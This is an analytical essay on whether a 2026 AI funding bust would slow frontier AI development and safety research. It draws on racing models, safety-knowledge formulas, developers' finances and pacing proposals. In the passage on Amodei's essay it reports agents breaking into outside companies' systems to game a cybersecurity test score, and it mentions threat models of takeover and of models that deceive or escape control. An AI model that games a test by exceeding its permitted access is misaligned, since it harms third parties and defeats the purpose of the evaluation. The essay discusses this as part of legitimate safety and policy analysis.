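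Neoclouds slow first when money is short because they have large debts and no older business to help pay them. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. That month it could still sell bonds at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, according to 赵's *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”*. The October selloff began partly because OpenAI, a neocloud customer, had postponed its stock-market listing and disclosed disappointing revenue, and because growth had slowed at Anthropic, another customer.

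When a neocloud can't borrow, its tenants keep the chips they already rent but may not get the next data center. A large tenant can build its own, as Anthropic has begun to do, while a small one may have to wait.

OpenAI depends more on new money than any other frontier developer. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the company expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In the third quarter, it had $10 billion of revenue and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. It has given investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round, which would cover only six months of its expected cash use in 2027. Borrowing is also expensive for OpenAI because it has no rating from the major credit agencies.

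OpenAI's plans grew just before money became harder to raise. In February it told investors that its compute would cost about $600 billion, but a July presentation put the cost at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In October it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

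Even so, OpenAI is not necessarily about to run out of money. It wants investors to value it at $1.25 trillion, and at half that valuation it could still raise $20 billion by selling about 3% of the company. Its difficulty may be getting the price it wants more than finding buyers. OpenAI also forecasts that its revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027, which would make it much easier to finance.

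Anthropic has made larger spending commitments but has more time to meet them. Its November filing shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

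Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that only $70 billion of the $895 billion in commitments is due within 12 months. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion before fees, and further shares in a private sale. It could therefore meet the next year's commitments more than three times over without new investors. Slow revenue growth is a bigger threat to Anthropic than being unable to sell bonds, because more than $800 billion of the payments is due after that. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second.

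xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is part of SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX can support xAI with money from rockets and satellites. It also rents computing to xAI's competitors, though, and Anthropic can leave its large contract at short notice after early 2027. A shortage that made Anthropic economize could therefore reach xAI through its parent company's rental income.

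Google would feel a shortage last, because it has advertising and cloud earnings and can still borrow almost as cheaply as before. Bonds for individual data centers are weaker, even when the tenant is a hyperscaler. 赵 reports that the bonds of a Georgia project leased to Microsoft fell below 88 cents on the dollar in October. But if a landlord can't borrow, the hyperscaler can often borrow in its own name and build the data center itself.

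Chinese developers are the hardest to rank. Alibaba can pay for AI out of its online shopping and cloud computing businesses, while the startup Moonshot has no comparable business. In October Moonshot priced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The low price could reflect low costs or subsidies from investors, so it doesn't show how long Moonshot could last without new funding. If private investors withdrew, the Chinese government might also support these companies. American limits on chip sales probably restrict them more than American bond yields do.

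### Whom an agreement would bind first

A pause can start with whoever has the most capable models. The 2023 open letter proposed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have stopped OpenAI immediately but let developers with weaker models continue until they caught up.

A similar threshold in October 2026 would have stopped companies in a very different order from a shortage of money. Willison reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. A ban on new models that scored above 54 would have stopped Anthropic and Moonshot first, while OpenAI and Google still had a little room to improve. Gaps this small depend on the choice of tests, so a regulator would need several measures. It would also need to examine unreleased models,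 which may be stronger than any on a public leaderboard.

Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research. It would bind every leading developer on the same day, however much money each had, so it would slow Google, which a shortage of capital might barely affect.

The nearest thing to an agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord asks for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese company signed it.

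### Whether the less careful would take the lead

One objection to relying on a bust is that careful developers might run out of money first and leave reckless ones in the lead. The autumn's figures only weakly support this, since Anthropic, whose chief executive called for pacing, is in a much stronger financial position than OpenAI. But people disagree about how careful each company is, and Karpf's doubts about industry self-regulation apply to Anthropic too.

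Existing income, cash and investors' confidence protect a company in a bust, and none of these depends much on how seriously the company takes safety. A bust could therefore shift the lead toward companies that take safety more seriously or toward those that take it less seriously. An agreement can at least make safety a condition of going ahead, if the condition is well written and someone enforces it.

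A bust could more plausibly make AI less safe by pushing customers toward open-weight models. Companies trying to save money would look for cheaper models. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't take them back or stop people from removing the safeguards. Competition on price already shows in Anthropic's accounts. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, but a company with large fixed commitments would find a price war harder to withstand in a bust.

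### How close the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open-weight release trails the first publicly available proprietary model with an equal or better score on a single index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind with a score of 323. Claude Fable 5.2 led the proprietary models with 368.

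Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private benchmarks may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. The gap can also change quickly. Kimi was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index in October but 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models probably explain some of the increase, though Raschka notes that the tests in that index change between versions.

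These figures bear on whether a bust would let China catch up with the United States. If Moonshot is three months behind and keeps its pace while the American frontier slows to half speed, it would catch up in six months. It would probably take longer, because followers learn from leaders and so would also slow down. In Gan's separate model of two rival countries, a follower takes a year to erase a six-month lead even if the leader stops completely.

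A bust could slow the American frontier by half only if it affected every American company near the front, because the country's lead is that of whichever company is ahead. Google and Anthropic could both keep going for some time, so a mild bust that mainly hurt neoclouds and OpenAI would do little to narrow the gap with China. A deep bust that also forced the hyperscalers to cut back could narrow it considerably, unless it spread to Chinese funding. A pause by the United States alone would narrow the gap faster, because it would stop all the American leaders at once. If China joined the pause, the gap could stay roughly the same.

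### What happens to a race when a competitor drops out

Rivalry affects how fast a developer wants to go, within the limit set by its money. Gan models three labs entering the takeoff period used in Gan's other papers. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three. If they survive, they compete for commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by about 2.5.

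Suppose a lab could slow down enough to arrive one month later. The delay usually reduces danger, because safety researchers have longer to work before each new level of capability. Gan calls the reduction the "value of a month", *V*, and measures it in percentage points of cumulative hazard, the total danger over the takeoff. Labs slow down until the value of another month falls to a certain hurdle:

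one rule for all labs: *V* = *r*

racing labs: *V* = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much the labs dislike waiting, and *N* is the number of labs. The contest sensitivity *κ* measures how much a month's head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth.

The racing hurdle is higher for two reasons. A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only 1/*N* of the danger it adds, which turns *r* into *N* × *r*. It also takes some of its rivals' chances of winning, which adds the rest of the hurdle. With *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5%, *π* at one half and three labs, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule it is 0.25%, because no lab loses its place in the race when every lab is delayed.

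| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One rule that binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing one of three labs lowers the hurdle to 5.0%. The remaining two labs cut research from 50% to 11% of their compute, which lengthens the takeoff by nearly ten months. These figures seem to favor a bust that eliminates a competitor.

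But this assumes that the industry is as dangerous with two labs as with three when all of them go at the same speed. Gan also gives a formula for the case where each lab adds its own danger, which puts the hurdle at 7.5% with two labs. Interpolation from Gan's other results suggests that the two remaining labs would then spend roughly 35% of their compute on research, and that the takeoff would last about 20 months, only two months longer than before. The chance of catastrophe would still fall to around 56%, mainly because there would be two dangerous projects instead of three, and only slightly because of the extra time.

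The survivors might also get the failed lab's chips, a possibility the model leaves out. If two labs that spent 11% of their compute on research split a third lab's chips equally, each would have 50% more compute, and the takeoff would shorten from 27.7 months to about 25.

A bust could also leave a lab in business but without enough money to do much research. Gan's closest case is a lab that voluntarily cuts its research to the level of the common rule while its two rivals face no limit. The rivals cut their research somewhat, from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that would come from applying the same limit to all three labs.

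Gan took the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk from AI Futures' example, and chose *κ* so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research, so the table isn't evidence of how fast labs will actually race. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The direction of the result is more robust than its size, at least within this model. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way.

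Gan's results suggest that openness could slow labs down, which complicates the worry about open-weight models. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, releases come months late and developers keep many of their methods private, so much of the incentive to race remains. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan does not model.

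### Whether fewer companies would find it easier to agree

Most of the companies likely to fail in a bust are not frontier developers. If Gartner is right about neoclouds, inspectors would have far fewer chip owners to deal with, but just as many labs would be racing to build the most capable model, and they would have as much reason to hurry.

OpenAI is the frontier developer with the most obvious need for money, but it is probably too valuable to close and more likely to be bought. If a hyperscaler without a leading model of its own bought it, the number of competitors would stay the same and OpenAI would gain a much richer backer. The number of competitors would fall only if another frontier developer bought OpenAI or if the new owner gave up frontier research.

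If two labs did remain, negotiations would be simpler and each could watch the other more closely. But in Gan's model, two racing labs have a hurdle of 5.0%, 20 times the hurdle under a common rule, so either would gain by breaking a voluntary promise to slow down. They would still need inspections and penalties. With one lab, the formula gives the same pace as the common rule without any agreement, but a single company would then control the most powerful technology in the country.

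Counting only American companies is also misleading. With Gan's value for contest sensitivity, a lab three months behind has about 80% of the leader's odds of winning, so Moonshot is nearly a full competitor if it is that close. An American bust might leave fewer labs in the United States and the most important remaining rival in China. An agreement would then need both governments.

Antitrust law could become a bigger obstacle to an agreement as the number of companies fell. A promise between the last two or three developers to improve their products more slowly would look a lot like a cartel. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. US guidance allows some joint research and standard-setting, depending on the effects on competition, and Gan suggests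 treating limits on research differently from agreements about prices or output. Congress could resolve the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, which would also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement.

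## What the time gained would be used for

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it to learn how to control AI systems or to govern them. During a capital shortage, that work would depend on companies trying to cut costs and on donors who may have lost money.

Amodei wants to slow down now but thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good plan for using the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to prevent such behavior was, Amodei says, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Researchers could still study these models in a bust, as long as somebody paid for their work and the chips.

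### How safety knowledge reduces the danger

Gan's papers on the takeoff period contain a formula for how much the extra months are worth. At any moment, the danger of catastrophe per month is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × *e*^(−*S*)

where *F* is capability, *h*(*F*) is the danger from having a model that capable in use, and *k*(*F*) is the danger from each further step in capability. A model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions, so *h* accrues every month. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, so *k* accrues only as capability rises. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both dangers for every later model.

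A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months. The danger from the steps stays the same, but the danger from models in use goes up because each one is in use for longer. By the formula, a year's standstill at the start of the takeoff would raise the risk of catastrophe from AI Futures' 75% to about 76% if nobody learned anything during the year. With safety research running at its normal level, the same year would lower the risk to 40%.

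Safety knowledge grows each month by

0.0861 × [½ + ½ × √(*s*/5%)]

where *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety research, normally 5%. The first half in the brackets stands for what a developer learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models that customers already use. The other half needs compute, with diminishing returns. At the normal share the danger halves about every eight months.

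| Share of compute for safety | Danger of later models after a year of learning | Risk of catastrophe if the takeoff lasts 24 months, not 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal (1.25%) | 0.46 of what it was | 80% |
| Normal (5%) | 0.36 | 65% |
| Four times normal (20%) | 0.21 | 36% |

The last column gives the formula's results for a slowdown that makes every stage of the takeoff last a third longer. If the developer keeps its safety share, the six extra months lower the risk from 75% to 65%. If it cuts the share to 25%, the slowdown leaves people worse off than no slowdown would. Safety knowledge then grows three quarters as fast for four thirds as long, so each model arrives with the same protection it would have had without the slowdown, but people are exposed to the model for longer.

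These numbers are illustrative. Gan chose 0.0861 so that a year's pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which is one reading of a judgment by AI Futures. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Even on these fairly optimistic assumptions, a year is not long. In the same paper's scenario, safety knowledge has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to keep the monthly risk near the 1% limit that AI Futures suggests, which means halving the danger almost six times. A developer that put all its compute into safety would need at least 17 months, and one that kept to the normal share would need nearly four years.

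### Taking the compute from customers

If more safety research is worth having, the compute for it has to come from some other use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether it should come from the compute used to serve customers or from capability research.

The lab in the model starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers. A regulator then divides the compute to minimize the chance of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late. Gan searches by computer for the best division, first with constant shares and then with shares that change as capability rises.

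If the share of compute that goes to safety stays constant, customers can fund a share of almost 15%, which cuts the risk from 75% to 58%. Spending the same budget early cuts it to 51%. The lab then starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In the model, early safety work achieves more for the same budget because it protects against every later AI model, and because customers lose less while compute is scarce and the AI models are weaker.

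On the same assumptions, moving compute to safety without delaying capability removes 24 percentage points of risk, while six extra months with the normal share of compute on safety remove 10. So how a developer uses its chips could easily matter more than how long it takes.

Capability research is sometimes the better source of compute for safety work. Taking compute from it gives safety researchers more time before each new model, but delays better services for customers. With a small budget, the choice depends on how much of the compute that capability research frees at the end of the takeoff could go to customers at once. If all of it could, customers would benefit a lot from finishing sooner, so they should give up the compute for the extra safety work. If none of it could, delay would do them little harm, and capability research should give up compute too. Gan calculates that when capability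 research takes more than 64% of compute, it should give some up regardless of how much customers could use. Gan also notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

Slowing capability research can also backfire if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, because the extra exposure to each model then outweighs what researchers learn in the extra time.

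The model is less useful to a developer in a bust. It measures customers' losses on an index of services, not in dollars, and assumes the lab's compute keeps growing whatever the lab earns. A company that is running out of cash can't take chips away from paying customers for work that brings in no revenue, and would more likely shift chips from that work to its customers.

### What a developer short of cash would cut

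Safety research is a small expense. It took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), though Gan adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. Cutting safety research by three quarters would free only 4.5% of that compute. A company that needed to save billions would have to find the savings elsewhere, which gives safety research some protection.

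But small teams that bring in no revenue are also easy to close. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in the mass layoffs of November 2022. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, though it kept a central office for responsible AI. Neither team worked on controlling advanced AI, so these cases are only a rough guide to what a frontier developer would do.

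In 2023, during an investment boom, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team in charge less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. If a safety team can struggle to get compute when capital is plentiful, it seems unlikely to do better in a shortage.

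A shortage of capital would probably reduce some kinds of safety work more than others. Companies need security, misuse filters and testing to sell to large customers and satisfy regulators, so this work pays for itself. Research into models that don't exist yet is much easier to postpone, and Gan's *S* depends mostly on that research.

It also matters where the company finds the compute to serve more paying customers. Gan reports that demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded supply, so a developer in that position can raise money quickly by selling capacity it now uses for research. This isn't bad in itself, since Larsen and Dean also want compute to move from capability research to customers.

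The company in their example uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research such as safety, and 19% for customers. If it doubled the customers' share by cutting both kinds of research by the same fraction, 28%, then by Gan's equations capability research would slow to 85% of its former pace and safety learning to 93%, so the company would become a little safer without intending to. Its safety researchers could lose about half of their compute before their learning also slowed to 85%.

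That result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no compute of its own. If all of it needs compute, equal cuts slow both kinds of research to 85% of their previous speed and the delay adds no protection. Gan also makes safety learning depend on the share of compute it receives, not the amount, so in the model it would not suffer if a company's total compute stopped growing, though real safety teams' work probably would.

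Under a deliberate policy, the share of resources going to safety research would not have to be left to chance. In Larsen and Dean's accounts for the same company, research other than capability work rises from 4% to 11% after a reallocation. If all of that were safety research, a year at 11% would multiply the danger of later models by about 0.28 in Gan's formula, compared with 0.38 at 4%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of capability work for such a rule. They prefer a narrower definition than one covering everything an AI company does, although the broader one would be harder to cheat. This is partly because the narrower definition leaves companies free to spend their remaining compute on safety. When a project's purpose is unclear, they would rather count it as capability work.

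Outsiders could at least find out what a company had cut. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access to its systems to check figures like these. The evaluators could report that the share going to safety had fallen, but they could not make the company restore it.

A shortage of cash would also affect release dates. Anthropic has told investors that it has delayed some models, and limited who could use others at first, so that its safety measures could keep up. A finished model earns nothing until customers can use it. OpenAI expects to use an average of about $3.75 billion in cash a month in 2026, and a company spending at that rate would find another month of testing much harder to accept if it had no new investors. In AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs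 to give safety measures* (2026), Joe Benton, a former member of an Anthropic safety team, says many safety researchers already feel that their companies "are trapped in a race". Fear of running out of money would add to that pressure.

In theory, more expensive compute could make AI developers either more or less safe. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models competing developers who spend on both safety and performance. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes them safer only if safety responds more than performance does to an equal increase in spending on both. If safety responds less, more expensive compute would lead them to choose more safety. Nobody knows which is true of frontier AI. The model also leaves out companies that are about to miss a payment, which are the most tempted to cut corners.

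### Donors whose wealth falls with AI shares

Much safety research happens outside the AI companies, in nonprofits and universities that rely on a few very rich donors. A lot of these donors' money comes from technology. Good Ventures, for example, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune began with Facebook shares. Other donors own stakes in Anthropic. An AI crash would therefore reduce donors' wealth and the companies' budgets at the same time. Other speculative investments would probably fall too, so diversifying would only partly protect donors.

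Something similar happened in November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended the FTX Future Fund, a major new source of money for AI safety. Groups that had planned around its grants had to find other funders or shrink.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. If AI shares halve and everything else falls by a fifth, the foundation is left with $6.2 billion. At the same 5%, its yearly grants drop from $500 million to $310 million. It could keep giving $500 million, about 8% of what it has left, for years. Whether grants fall therefore depends on the donor's willingness to give away a larger share as well as on the market.

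Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have more to spend if AI advances quickly and the danger is greatest, a strategy known as mission hedging. They have less to spend if AI stalls, but there is also less to worry about. But AI shares can fall while AI keeps improving. A jump in interest rates or a surplus of data centers could cause a crash that adds at most a few months to the time available for safety work, and safety groups would lose funding just when they needed it.

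Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made this a bigger issue. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, and presumably most of that wealth is Anthropic stock. If even a small part goes to AI safety, it could exceed everything the field has received so far. But founders and employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, so a crash in early 2027 could shrink the gifts before they are made. Safety groups that are already hiring in expectation of that money are taking a financial risk, perhaps without realizing it.

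### Safety research by AI, and the chips it needs

AI systems already do some of the research at frontier developers, so a safety team that lost staff in a bust could try to replace them with AI agents, without having to pay salaries.

Using AI agents for safety research would shift part of its cost from salaries to computing, because both the agents and the experiments they propose run on chips. In the July week that EconoTimes describes, research done by AI used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute. That figure includes all research done by AI, on safety or anything else. If chips became scarce, safety agents would compete for them with agents working to make the next model more capable.

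AI may also be unable to do all of the safety research. According to METR's autumn assessment, AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. If safety research is similar, a developer that replaced its safety staff with AI to save money would lose the people who do the hardest work. Experienced researchers are hard to replace after a bust, because they take years to train and many would have found other jobs.

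Gan's advice to do safety work early holds unless safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the takeoff. Automated researchers might well make it that productive, and extra months late in the takeoff would then be more useful than extra months now, as AI Futures believes they are. A bust in 2027 would come whether or not the automated researchers were ready, and by slowing AI it would delay them too.

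### Cheaper staff and chips, and more time for governments

A bust would help some safety groups recruit. Some engineers who know how frontier models work would lose their jobs, and others would have less reason to stay at their companies if their shares had lost most of their value. Nonprofits, universities and government institutes can rarely match the pay at AI companies during a boom, but in a bust they could hire people who would have turned them down a year earlier.

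Chips would also be cheaper to rent, although larger companies might take most of them. Even with the 31% more computing per dollar in the earlier bankrupt neocloud example, a group that lost 38% of its funding in the foundation example could rent only about four fifths as much as before. Only groups with secure budgets would gain, such as a government institute whose funding the legislature had already approved.

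Cheap chips also don't give outside researchers access to the best models. They can learn much from open-weight models, but these trail the frontier by some months. They need the developer's permission to study the internals of a newer closed model, and a struggling company may not want to spend staff time helping them.

Governments need time more than chips. A legislature takes about as long to pass a law in a bust as in a boom, and a year of delay helps it as much whether lenders or regulators caused the delay. Amodei wants part of any extra time to go to public deliberation about how society uses AI. Larsen and Dean put even more weight on this. They think the year their cap might gain is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable system of control.

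Officials would find it harder to use the time in a bust than in a deliberate pause. In a pause, they would already have decided that AI is dangerous and would have a law or an agreement to build on. In a bust, they might be busy with failing lenders and rising unemployment, and many would feel less urgency about AI if the public took the losses as proof that it had been hype. They also wouldn't know how long they had, because investors could come back before a bill left committee.

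## What ends each slowdown: returning capital or safety conditions

A finance-driven slowdown ends when enough investors expect to make money again, whether or not anyone has learned to control the models being funded. A deliberate pause can have conditions for restarting, but few of the designs available in late 2026 have clear ones. Some end on a set date or when a company decides it is ready, and those that require evidence of safety rely on tests that nobody yet knows how to run.

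### What brings the money back

Lower interest rates could end a shortage of capital even if nothing about AI changed. A data center that could not repay its loans at 12% might be able to at 9%. Higher revenue at AI companies would end the shortage more directly, because lenders in the autumn of 2026 mainly doubted that these companies would earn enough to pay their rent.

Confidence can also change by itself. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, Stringham (2026) cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers. A record net 38% said companies were investing too much in AI, and 52% expected at least one of the largest builders to announce a spending cut within six months. Such opinions can reverse quickly, as AI borrowing did between September and November.

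Safety affects these decisions only a little. Customers pay for reliability and security, but they can't tell whether the next model will deceive its developers and don't pay anyone to find out.

Investors are most likely to return on news that models have become more capable. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, argues that markets fell because spending on data centers had become unsustainable, while the technology was improving faster than ever. Cahn, who invests in startups and so has an interest in optimism, describes AI that has become very good at hardware engineering and can design chips, and expects the wider market to notice six months to a year later. If that is right, the same advances that made a slowdown valuable for safety could also end it.

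Rebound scaling is faster-than-usual growth in AI investment and training after a slowdown ends. Its speed would depend on the supply of equipment as well as on lending. Sites that lacked only chips would restart first, and chip makers that had cut production would have to expand it again. Suppose a shortage slows the growth of research compute from 4.5-fold a year to about 2.1-fold for two years. Developers' compute would then grow 4.5-fold over the two years instead of about 20-fold. To return to their old path within another two years, they would have to expand about 9.5-fold a year, using factories that had just lost orders. They would more likely make up part of the shortfall, with help from methods that had gone unused.

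Funding for AI research has collapsed twice before, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill persuaded the British government to stop paying for most AI research, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its support at about the same time. Funding returned within a decade, after companies found a use for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One of these programs saved the computer maker Digital Equipment tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan also began a large national AI program, and the United States and Britain responded with their own in 1983.

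The second winter began in the late 1980s, when expert systems proved expensive to maintain and the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed. The recovery took much longer this time, and private money did not return on a large scale until after 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognizing images. Those networks ran on graphics chips whose development had been paid for by video-game players.

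Useful products brought the money back after both winters, and fear of a foreign rival helped bring it back after the first. Safety played no part in either recovery. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and AI companies in the 1980s had nothing like the $17 billion that Anthropic took in last quarter, so a twenty-year gap looks unlikely now. Rivalry could work much as it did in 1983. If American AI investment collapsed while China kept building, the US government might decide to pay for the restart itself.

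Some people expect AI progress to be much harder to restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that only steadily improving chips and growing investment drive AI, and that the investment depends on momentum. On this view, once the momentum breaks, only improving chips still drive AI. This account omits better methods, which would make the next round of investment more attractive.

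### Amodei's waiting periods and thresholds

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies' systems to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposes that each developer give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of AI development, and that they try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

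The essay has no exit criteria in the strict sense. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators would confirm that they had. The evaluators would report incidents, help assess alignment and check that companies keep their commitments, but these duties don't include the power to hold a model back.

The sequel comes closer to a restart rule. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law based on five principles:

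1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier developer.
4. Companies wait before they use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.
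5. Past certain capability thresholds, the government blocks training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period in the fourth principle would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants it to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

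*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives AI Futures' estimates of how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | What ends it | Who can extend it | Median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it keeps to it throughout the takeoff | The date | Anthropic | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
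| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | The date, unless the agency extends it | A government agency | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Anthropic's own judgment that it is ready | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The six-week delay gains only days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks the modeled effect is slightly too small. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without giving the world much more time.

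Companies could also get around the legal wait by releasing many small improvements, since it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait covers every improvement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that even if six more generations of models separate us from losing control, 14 days for each adds up to less than three months. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

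Parekh reports that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, improve. This is the closest of the company's voluntary steps to a pause with exit criteria. But Anthropic decides when the classifiers have improved enough, and it can keep using the models itself in the meantime.

### Who can tell that a model is safe enough

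The fifth principle is the only one that makes progress depend directly on safety, but critics at AI Futures think it would fail in practice. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, examines rules that require a company to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies and politicians pressed them to approve, and Westover expects developers to continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval. Auditors could also favor some companies over others, or hold all of them back so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

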